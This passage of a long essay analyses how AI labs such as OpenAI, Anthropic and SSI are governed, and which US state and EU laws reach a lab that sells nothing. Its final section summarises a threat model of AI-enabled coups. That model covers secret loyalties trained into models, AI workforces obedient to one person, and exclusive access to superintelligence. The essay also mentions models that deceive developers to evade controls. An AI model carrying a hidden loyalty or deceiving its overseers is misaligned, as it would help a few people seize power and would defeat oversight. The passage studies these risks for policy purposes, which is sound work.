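The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days and discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the idea. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Altman had to accept an investigation and didn't get his board seat back until March 2024.

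Nobody broke OpenAI's rules when the directors fired Altman in 2023 and then had to reverse the decision and replace themselves, since they had the legal power to do both. Sutskever and Brockman had doubted in 2017 that any one person's departure could restrain such a company, but in 2023 nearly all the employees threatened to leave at once, and a rich investor was ready to hire them.

Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, which he put down to the board's inexperience. The directors might have won if they had explained themselves, spoken to Microsoft beforehand and had a successor ready, so the case doesn't show that staff and investors always beat a board. The law firm also found that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the case provides little evidence of how employees would react if a board stopped a system it thought was dangerous.

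OpenAI rewrote its rules in an October 2025 restructuring, which it negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its non-profit still appoints the directors of the business. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that if the agreement kept OpenAI from getting a good price when it sells shares to the public, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify it.

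At SSI, Sutskever is now in Altman's position. He is the chief executive, he attracted the researchers, and much of the $32 billion valuation depends on his reputation. If SSI's board dismissed him, the staff and investors would probably want him back even more than OpenAI's wanted Altman, because OpenAI had a popular product it could keep selling without Altman. SSI's employees could also threaten to leave if they opposed Sutskever's decisions, since Meta and others would gladly hire them. That gives them some influence over him, but only over decisions they know about and are willing to resign over.

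### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, well before the board dispute, and chose a different arrangement. Their company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this wasn't enough, because the legal form lets directors consider the public without making them answer to it.

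Anthropic therefore created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. They elect and can remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic's executives picked the first five, according to a later note to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. This arrangement is a check on investors, but the trustees answer mainly to each other, and the public has no more say than it has at SSI.

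The trust's majority can also be smaller in practice than on paper. When loops described the board on 7 October 2026, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats but had filled only three, because nobody had replaced Jay Kreps after he resigned in May. For about five months, the board had been evenly split, with three directors on each side. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the trust was meant to check, could break a tie on any matter in which he had no conflict of interest.

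Stockholders can also bypass the trustees by amending the Trust. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who worked on the design explained that this takes a supermajority, and that the required majority grows as the technology becomes more powerful. They presented the amendment power as protection against trustees who behave badly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could make such changes without the trustees' consent, on terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. If the threshold is low, a few large investors could remove the check just when it began to cost them money.

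The rule for overriding the trustees isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private in early October, as was a voting agreement that might determine whom the trust appoints.

### What the share offering revealed

Anthropic disclosed much more when it prepared to go public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic* dates the first day of trading to 19 November and reports much the same division of power from the final prospectus.

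| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own together | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes, including the election of the other directors |
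| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The Class F share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in advance that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The Class F is a single share with no financial value, and selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute it. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, so four people can normally decide any general question put to shareholders. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that if no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

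This is quite different from what Musk asked for in 2017. No single founder controls the vote, and the seven founders have almost equal personal holdings. The largest is less than 2 per cent bigger than the smallest, according to figures that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the revised prospectus.

Founder control can also end. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. While only three founders remain, two could normally direct 50.1 per cent of the votes. Once the founders' share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports, which would slow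 any takeover of the board.

The trust keeps its majority of board seats throughout, but the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to appoint directors willing to do it. The trust is meant to keep the board independent, but because it controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, where she can help choose candidates for the board.

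If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the founders couldn't replace those directors in an ordinary vote, because only the trust elects them. But the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which should favour people who care about more than the share price.

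If he is right, Anthropic's rules give its employees a formal vote alongside the founders, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign. That might make a crisis more orderly, but it also makes the trust weaker than its board majority suggests. The trust could restrain the founders only while a good part of the staff supported it.

Anthropic's investors would have less formal power than they might expect. Zvi reports that Google and Amazon get Class N shares, which carry no general votes. But both could still have influence as suppliers, because Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but the computers it supplied and the jobs it offered OpenAI's staff mattered more than a vote would have.

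No public dispute has yet tested the trust, so Anthropic's case is evidence about the trust's design rather than its behaviour. The trustees may be braver than their critics expect. They include the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Zvi thinks the trustees look like a good governance body, but not one that specialises in AI safety.

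The comparison with SSI is mostly about what people can check. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque a few days before the filing, and would still have some reason to do so after it. But anyone can now read who elects Anthropic's directors and argue about whether the trust is strong enough, which nobody outside SSI can do for SSI. SSI has only two of its three founders left, which would already put it below the minimum that Anthropic set for keeping founder control.

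### Can founder control protect a mission?

Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This is nearly the opposite of the view so far, in which the founders have looked like the people who need restraining. The company also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. Its leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so they have less to gain personally from putting profit first.

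Founders' voting control could help a laboratory put safety ahead of revenue. Suppose a laboratory finds a serious flaw in its best model and wants to delay the release for a year. Shareholders who expected a year of revenue could try to replace the management, but founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes could block them. OpenAI's dispute showed how quickly people with money at stake can organise. A board that wanted to slow down for safety could face the same revolt, and it would help if people who agreed with the board held a block of votes.

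But founders can use the same votes against anyone, including a board that tries to check them. At OpenAI, the board was trying to check Altman, who was himself a founder. If he and Brockman had held a majority of the votes for the board, they could have settled the matter without any letter from the staff. Founder control protects a mission only as long as the founders believe in it, and they also decide what the mission requires.

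Investors sometimes push for more safety. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Mark Zuckerberg's control of the votes had allowed Meta to ignore those shareholders, even though they were speaking for the public in this case.

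For SSI, the argument is strongest while the company is still doing research. If its founders and staff hold most of the votes, they can turn down an investor who wants a chatbot released quickly. Once they have a superintelligence, the main problem is now protecting other people from the company. SSI could keep founder votes as a protection against investors and give an outside body a veto over how it uses the finished system. Anthropic has gone part of the way by separating the election of most directors from the founders' votes, but its trustees cannot directly veto what the company does with a model.

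### How far three cases can go

Different cases could support a different conclusion. In April 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy. MacArthur was far more popular than Truman, and huge crowds welcomed him home, but he was not reinstated. A list that began with MacArthur and left out Altman would make formal authority look much stronger.

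OpenAI and Anthropic aren't independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies depend on a few giant suppliers of computing power. Checks that work quietly are also hard to study, because outsiders may never hear about it if a board talks a chief executive out of something reckless. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's failure comes from a lawsuit between its founders.

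Hindsight makes the outcomes look more certain than they were. On the Sunday night after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's board had just named a new chief executive and might still have won. The Chicago scientists wrote the Franck Report before anyone had tested a bomb, and the officials who ignored it didn't know how soon Japan would surrender. The report now looks like a warning that everyone should have heeded because the arms race it predicted did happen.

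None of these cases involved a superintelligence, and in all of them the people in charge needed many other people. Truman could stop a third atomic bomb because soldiers and technicians still had to ship it, assemble it and fly it to Japan. OpenAI's staff could bring back Altman by threatening to leave, because the company was worth little without them. If a superintelligence could do the engineers' work, the company might no longer need them to stay.

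## Which laws and market pressures reach a laboratory that sells nothing

A company that no longer needed its engineers would still have to deal with outsiders. Customers can leave, investors and suppliers can set conditions, and courts, regulators and legislatures can give orders. SSI deliberately avoided having customers. It has probably also avoided the strictest parts of American AI law, perhaps unintentionally, because the states that regulate AI laboratories use sales to decide which ones are "large".

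### Customers and investors

Customers can find a system's faults and demand repairs. SSI does not face this pressure, but some other neolabs do. Singh reports that Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, has launched Tinker, a platform where outside developers customise AI models. A developer who found something alarming there could make it public.

Still, customers don't hold a company to account as voters would, because they mostly care about whether a product works for them. A bank would be unlikely to cancel its subscription because a system gave banks too much power. SSI's lack of customers therefore limits what the public knows about the company more than it limits the public's control over it.

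Investors can put pressure on SSI by refusing to invest until they see the research, and by bargaining for board seats, vetoes and regular reports. If the company lies to them, they can sue, because American securities law forbids fraud in private share sales as well as public ones. But they don't normally make what they learn public.

As Zvi wrote in *AI #193*, Anthropic's revised prospectus for its public share offering warned that the company might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anyone could read that warning. SSI does not have to publish anything similar. A private company that sells shares to wealthy investors usually files only a short notice, and it generally has to start publishing regular reports once it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 shareholders of record. SSI has about 50 employees and gets most of its money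 from large backers, so it could stay below the shareholder limit for years.

### NVIDIA as a private check

SSI can operate without customers, but it needs computers, so the company that supplies them has some power over it. When NVIDIA invested in SSI, Levy wrote that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer", as Dina reported.

NVIDIA has already seen some of SSI's research. It can also roughly estimate how large a training run SSI could attempt, and when, from the number of chips SSI orders and their delivery dates. NVIDIA could delay a shipment or make it conditional on safety tests. Neither company has said whether their agreement includes such a condition.

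This check is unreliable. NVIDIA sells more chips if SSI grows, so it would lose money by asking SSI to slow down. SSI could also go back to Google's chips, which it used before. NVIDIA might intervene if it thought SSI was about to ruin NVIDIA's business, but many uses of a superintelligence could harm the public without harming a chipmaker.

Voters don't choose NVIDIA's directors either, but politicians can influence the company. Zvi's *AI #195* reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. A week later, *AI #196* reported that share prices had fallen so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him. This is one commentator's account, but if it is right, a president can help decide who runs SSI's most important supplier without a new law. Trump reportedly acted because share prices were falling, so the episode hardly counts as public oversight of AI.

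Congress has also questioned Huang. According to reports Zvi relays in *AI #197*, he mostly answered that he didn't know or couldn't recall. Legislators trying to learn about SSI from its supplier could expect similar answers.

### Courts

A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives testify under oath, powers that customers and journalists lack. The public can read Sutskever's old emails and his account of Altman's dismissal largely because Musk sued OpenAI.

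But someone with a legal claim has to bring the case. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and could afford years of litigation. SSI has no customers who could sue over a defective product, and American courts generally won't hear a case from a citizen who is worried about superintelligence but can't show a personal injury.

The new state laws on AI add few ways to sue. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California lets only its attorney general seek fines, but it allows certain employees to sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger. These employees can ask for an injunction and recover their lawyers' fees. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

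These special protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. At a company of 50 people, that might be a handful, although California's general whistleblower law protects the rest. So courts can reach SSI, but probably only after an employee speaks up, an investor feels cheated or someone is hurt.

### Two thresholds in three states

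Regulators can act before anyone is injured if a law gives them something to enforce. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI models. New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

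All three use the same two thresholds. A company becomes a *frontier developer* if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or starts a training run that it intends to take past that number. It becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, shows how much depends on the revenue threshold. Every frontier developer must do the following:

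- publish a basic report when it deploys a new model, with its intended uses and any restrictions
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let risk staff report dangers without punishment, and tell them about this right

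A large frontier developer must also write, publish and obey a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company. About every three months, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also give its risk staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

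California's legislators considered internal deployment, but the rules that deal with it most directly apply only to companies with large sales. A laboratory following a straight shot would use its models internally for years without selling anything.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter about incidents, which frontier developers must report within 72 hours. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SSI's known offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so the law may not apply to it unless it uses a data centre in the state. The act has no whistleblower section.

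New York also requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. Privately held companies must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the previous five years. The list would show whether Gross kept a large stake in SSI after leaving for Meta, and whether NVIDIA's stake is as big as press reports imply. But SSI would have to file it only if it met the revenue threshold and had a link to New York.

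Illinois has gone furthest by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Under the Senate's version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, which would rule out an investor such as NVIDIA as an auditor. The developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

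The audit rules also suggest that SSI's secrecy needn't prevent outside review, because a developer can make auditors work on its premises, forbid them to copy anything and restrict their note-taking. Auditors could also leave their phones in SSI's Faraday cage, as everyone else there does.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because the leading developers will deploy their models in all of them. That is probably true of companies with products to sell across the country. A company that deploys nothing doesn't have to enter those markets. (The firm also lists anonymous reporting with monthly updates among the ways Illinois goes beyond California, but California's act already requires both.)

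### A company with 50,000 chips and no revenue

Suppose a company in California has no revenue, no affiliates and no released products. It runs 50,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, but the company gets only 40 per cent of that in practice, which is fairly normal for a large training run. The total is

50,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

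The run passes the 10^26 threshold on its twenty-ninth day, but the company would count as a frontier developer from the first day because it started the run intending to pass that threshold.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report about the model | Only once it deploys the model | Only once it deploys the model in scope of the act | Only once it deploys the model |
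| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days | Only with a link to New York, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Only with a link to New York | Yes |
| Protect risk staff who report dangers | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
| Publish and obey a safety framework | No | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | No |
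| Disclose its main owners | Not in the act | No | No |
| Hire an independent auditor | Not in the act | Not in the act | No |
| Pay the act's civil fines for violations | No | No | No |

The Illinois column assumes that the law applies to a company based entirely in California. The company might dispute this because the Senate's text has no general condition like New York's.

The last row weakens the rows marked "yes", because each law sets civil fines only for large frontier developers. If the company hid a serious incident, it would break California's SB 53, but the attorney general couldn't collect a fine under that law's penalty section. California's general law against unfair business practices might still allow one, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. An employee could also report the incident to the attorney general and would be legally protected from punishment.

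Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has ever passed 10^26 operations, but the example is probably within its reach. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 50,000 chips use 75 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the electrical capacity FutureSearch expects SSI to have in 2028.

If SSI passes the threshold, its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities could matter legally, because it is a statement about how SSI manages catastrophic risk. But the promise is vague, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so SSI would have little to fear unless its own records contradicted the promise. SSI also makes few claims for regulators to check.

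### What the thresholds miss

SSI has raised about $8 billion, but money from investors isn't revenue. Interest on its cash might count, since SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue, but $8 billion at 4 per cent would earn only $320 million a year, and SSI has presumably spent some of the money.

An affiliate's revenue also counts towards the threshold, but only if one company controls the other or a third party controls both. NVIDIA probably doesn't control SSI. If it paid $5 billion and SSI was worth $32 billion before the deal, NVIDIA owns about 13.5 per cent, though its contract could give it more power than that. If Meta had bought SSI, as it reportedly tried to, the combined companies would easily have exceeded the revenue threshold, so SSI avoids some public oversight by staying independent.

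The law also bases its revenue test on the previous calendar year. A laboratory could finish a superintelligence in January and sell a billion dollars' worth of access to it by March, and the duties of a large frontier developer would still not begin until the following January. This delay hardly matters for a company whose sales grow slowly, but if a company plans to release nothing until it has superintelligence, the delay covers the public's first months of living with the system.

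The compute threshold has a different weakness, because it works only if powerful models need enormous training runs. The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told Globes that SSI would focus on lean models that don't need much processing power. If he is right, SSI could build something dangerous with fewer than 10^26 operations, without ever qualifying as a frontier developer. But SSI has also said it wants ten times as much computing power, which suggests that it still needs large amounts.

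Continual learning could instead bring a model that started below the computing threshold above it. The laws count computing used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications, as well as for the original training. If a model keeps changing its weights as it reads, each change might add to the total. The statutes don't explain how to count the computing for a model that never finishes training.

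For anyone worried about power concentration, the definition of *catastrophic risk* matters even more than the thresholds. In all three states, it means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must also have done at least one of the following:

- helped someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
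- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A chief executive who used an obedient superintelligence to take over a country's institutions without violence might do none of these things. If he ordered a cyberattack and supervised it closely, the attack would fall outside the second item because it had human oversight. Other criminal laws would still apply, but the AI statutes deal mainly with weapons and runaway systems, and much less with systems that work exactly as their owners intend.

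One reporting duty would be useful even inside a secretive laboratory. California requires frontier developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls. The duty applies even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. If SSI is above the compute threshold and catches a model in the kind of dishonesty Sutskever has hinted at, it has to tell the state within 15 days. The state must keep the report confidential, though officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

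### Why legislatures chose revenue

A legislature could put SSI under the stricter rules by changing a definition. It can also hold hearings, compel people to testify and impose new duties, so it has more potential power over the company than any customer or investor would.

California's legislators put a revenue threshold in SB 53 because they did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote in the bill that such companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need more legislation. The threshold was reasonable in 2025, when most companies with a dangerous model also had many customers.

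The bill's sponsors narrowed it as it moved through the legislature to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust part of the law by regulation. Even the $100 million threshold would not have covered a company with no sales, and the audits would not necessarily have helped unless the sponsors had applied them to every frontier developer.

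The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a test that fits SSI much better. It covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such training. The company with 50,000 chips would use 120 million chip-hours in its 100 days, which would cost $240 million at $2 an hour, so it would have qualified without selling anything. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

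Spending is harder for outsiders to observe than revenue, and a company can dispute how much it spent on a particular model. But regulators could check a spending claim against the records of a chip supplier or cloud company. A spending test would also exempt the small start-ups that legislators wanted to protect, since they can't afford a $100 million training run.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether "large frontier developer" still covers "well-resourced" companies at the frontier, and whether outsiders can verify which companies qualify. A laboratory with $8 billion and no sales would be an obvious example for its first report. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

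Other legislatures are considering more audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license independent organisations to audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. If Congress copied the states' definition of "large", the federal law would exclude SSI nationwide. It could also replace parts of the state laws, because California's does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

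SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A laboratory that became a government project, as Brockman in 2017 expected OpenAI to do, could therefore face less oversight from California while working for a very powerful customer.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company with 50,000 chips would pass that threshold on its third day. A company that provides such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

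The Act requires developers to send disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California makes them publish their transparency reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A secretive company might find the European approach easier to accept, since it could share details with officials without giving them to rivals.

Many of the Act's duties depend on *placing on the market*, which means making a system or general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The company doesn't have to charge for it, so a free download can count. Keeping a model inside a laboratory in Palo Alto normally doesn't count as placing it on the market.

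The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. SSI couldn't easily rely on this exemption if it used a model to manage its investments. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it would probably protect most of what SSI does until SSI had a finished system.

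It is harder to establish that the EU AI Act covers a company that finishes a powerful model and then uses it only internally. The argument for regulating such a company starts with the Act's requirement that providers assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Commission also expects providers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, and they may learn this before training ends. The Act also treats a company as putting an AI system into service if it supplies the system for its own use in the Union.

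The opposing argument is that "own use" in this definition refers to systems, while the heaviest duties for advanced AI apply to providers of models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, would exempt purely internal processes from the duties for models if they aren't essential to providing others with a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

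A company and a regulator could both use that recital. The company might call an AI that does its research an internal process, and the regulator could answer that the company can't build its next product without it. A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage would surely also affect people's rights, but the regulator could make that argument only if it knew the system existed.

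SSI has no known office in the European Union, so even the broad reading might not cover it until it offered something to Europeans. The fines wouldn't deter it much either. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Since SSI has no revenue, it would face at most 15 million euros, or about 0.2 per cent of the money it has raised.

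### Promises without laws

Several laboratories voluntarily accepted more oversight in the autumn of 2026. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that companies must slow improvements in AI capabilities. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

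Embedded evaluators could be very useful at a company like SSI because they wouldn't have to wait for a product, and they could notice if researchers started relying on a model that nobody had tested properly. But the company lets them in and can normally ask them to leave. They would be a much stronger check on the company if a law protected their access and let them take concerns to a public authority. OpenAI later announced its own arrangement, which Zvi described as "at least some form of" embedded evaluation.

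Amodei has since called for legislation too. A second part of his essay lists five elements he thinks an AI law needs, along with steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. A law would answer the main objection to voluntary promises, that the companies most in need of oversight can decline to make them. It would help with SSI only if it covered companies without revenue.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

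SSI didn't sign, even though its founders say they intend to build only superintelligence. Two of the six signatories, NVIDIA and Google, have investment ties to SSI. Their signatures don't bind SSI, but either company could ask it to accept the same terms as a condition of investing again. Neither has announced making such a request.

SSI doesn't appear to have announced any embedded evaluators or publicly joined a comparable scheme. It could have a private agreement with a government testing institute, which would fit its usual secrecy. A private agreement might make SSI safer, but it wouldn't give the public any reason to trust the company.

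OpenAI wants a standard that every laboratory could meet. It thinks the conditions for passing the first capability threshold should focus on "monitorability", roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. SSI could make that commitment without revealing any research.

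### Are the companies with products any more democratic?

A defender of SSI could fairly question how much this oversight of its rivals has achieved. Those rivals don't answer to an electorate either. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company writes the framework, and a $1 million fine is small for a business with billions in revenue.

OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating. Competition does limit any company, including SSI, whose rivals can match its systems. But it isn't democratic control, and that limit would disappear in the single-project scenario.

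SSI therefore differs from its rivals mainly in what outsiders can find out and enforce. Researchers can test the models OpenAI sells, and officials in California can read summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Selling products doesn't make OpenAI democratic, but legislators can use what is learned to write better laws. With SSI, they would have to begin with rumours and a short statement on a website.

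Governments also have powers that apply to a company whether or not it sells anything. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order didn't depend on revenue or a public release, so SSI would have had to report if it had started a large enough training run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

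Export law could also apply to SSI, because sending controlled technology from Palo Alto to Tel Aviv counts as an export. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Both administrations acted without a new vote in Congress, which is quick in an emergency but gives the public little assurance that a safeguard will last.

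A president can't simply take over a laboratory. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. That ruling protects companies from presidents who want more power for themselves. It also means a lawful takeover of SSI would probably need a statute, and Congress would have to recognise the danger early enough to pass one.

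## Could insiders use a finished system in secret? Threat models, experiments and exercises

Congress can respond to a danger only if it hears about it, and the staff of a secretive laboratory would know first. But some of the staff might pose the danger themselves. A chief executive and a few trusted colleagues could start using a working superintelligence to gain political power before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

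In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how insiders could secretly use advanced AI to seize power. They worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. No public evidence suggests that anyone at SSI intends to seize power, but Sutskever and Brockman's objection to Musk's plan in 2017 didn't depend on his intentions either.

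### How a few people could take control

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but established democracies rarely had one. Their soldiers stayed loyal to democratic institutions and expected other soldiers to do the same. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a newspaper about it. An AI workforce might do none of these things if its developers trained it to obey one person.

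Such a workforce could come from a series of ordinary decisions. In one of Forethought's examples, a laboratory builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. Nobody has planned a coup, but the company now has AI engineers that will do unethical things as long as they are legal. In another example, an army facing a foreign rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.

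A leader could also hide whom a system serves. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person's or group's interests. The system would seem to work for its owner. At present, a chief executive who wanted such a system would need a lot of technical help, and the helpers might object. If AI systems had replaced the engineers, he could give the order to them instead. They would pass the loyalty on to the next generation of systems, and eventually a government or army might unknowingly buy a later system that had it. The buyer would test the system first, but perhaps with weaker tools than the developer's.

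Finally, a leader might have much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects, and expects access within each project to narrow. Companies have good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public and from most of their own staff, but a chief executive could demand an exception for himself, saying it would make him more productive. Once AI systems did the research, the human researchers would no longer need access. He could then get better advice than any opponent on elections, alliances and constitutional loopholes.

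The advantage could be enormous. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a project might run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Because the copies would run around the clock, every day, they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that a copy needs no more computation than a human brain, which is still uncertain.

SSI's plan leads most directly to exclusive access, because a straight shot to superintelligence keeps every copy inside the company until the system is finished. Secret loyalties would be less useful while SSI sells nothing, because it couldn't use a disloyal system to take over an army that hadn't bought one. They would become more useful once SSI started selling. If SSI were far ahead by then, its customers would have no equally capable system from another company to check SSI's.

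### Safeguards and their weak points

Forethought recommends writing rules against coups into the documents that specify how a model should behave. It says AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a laboratory's security or build secret loyalties into a model. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

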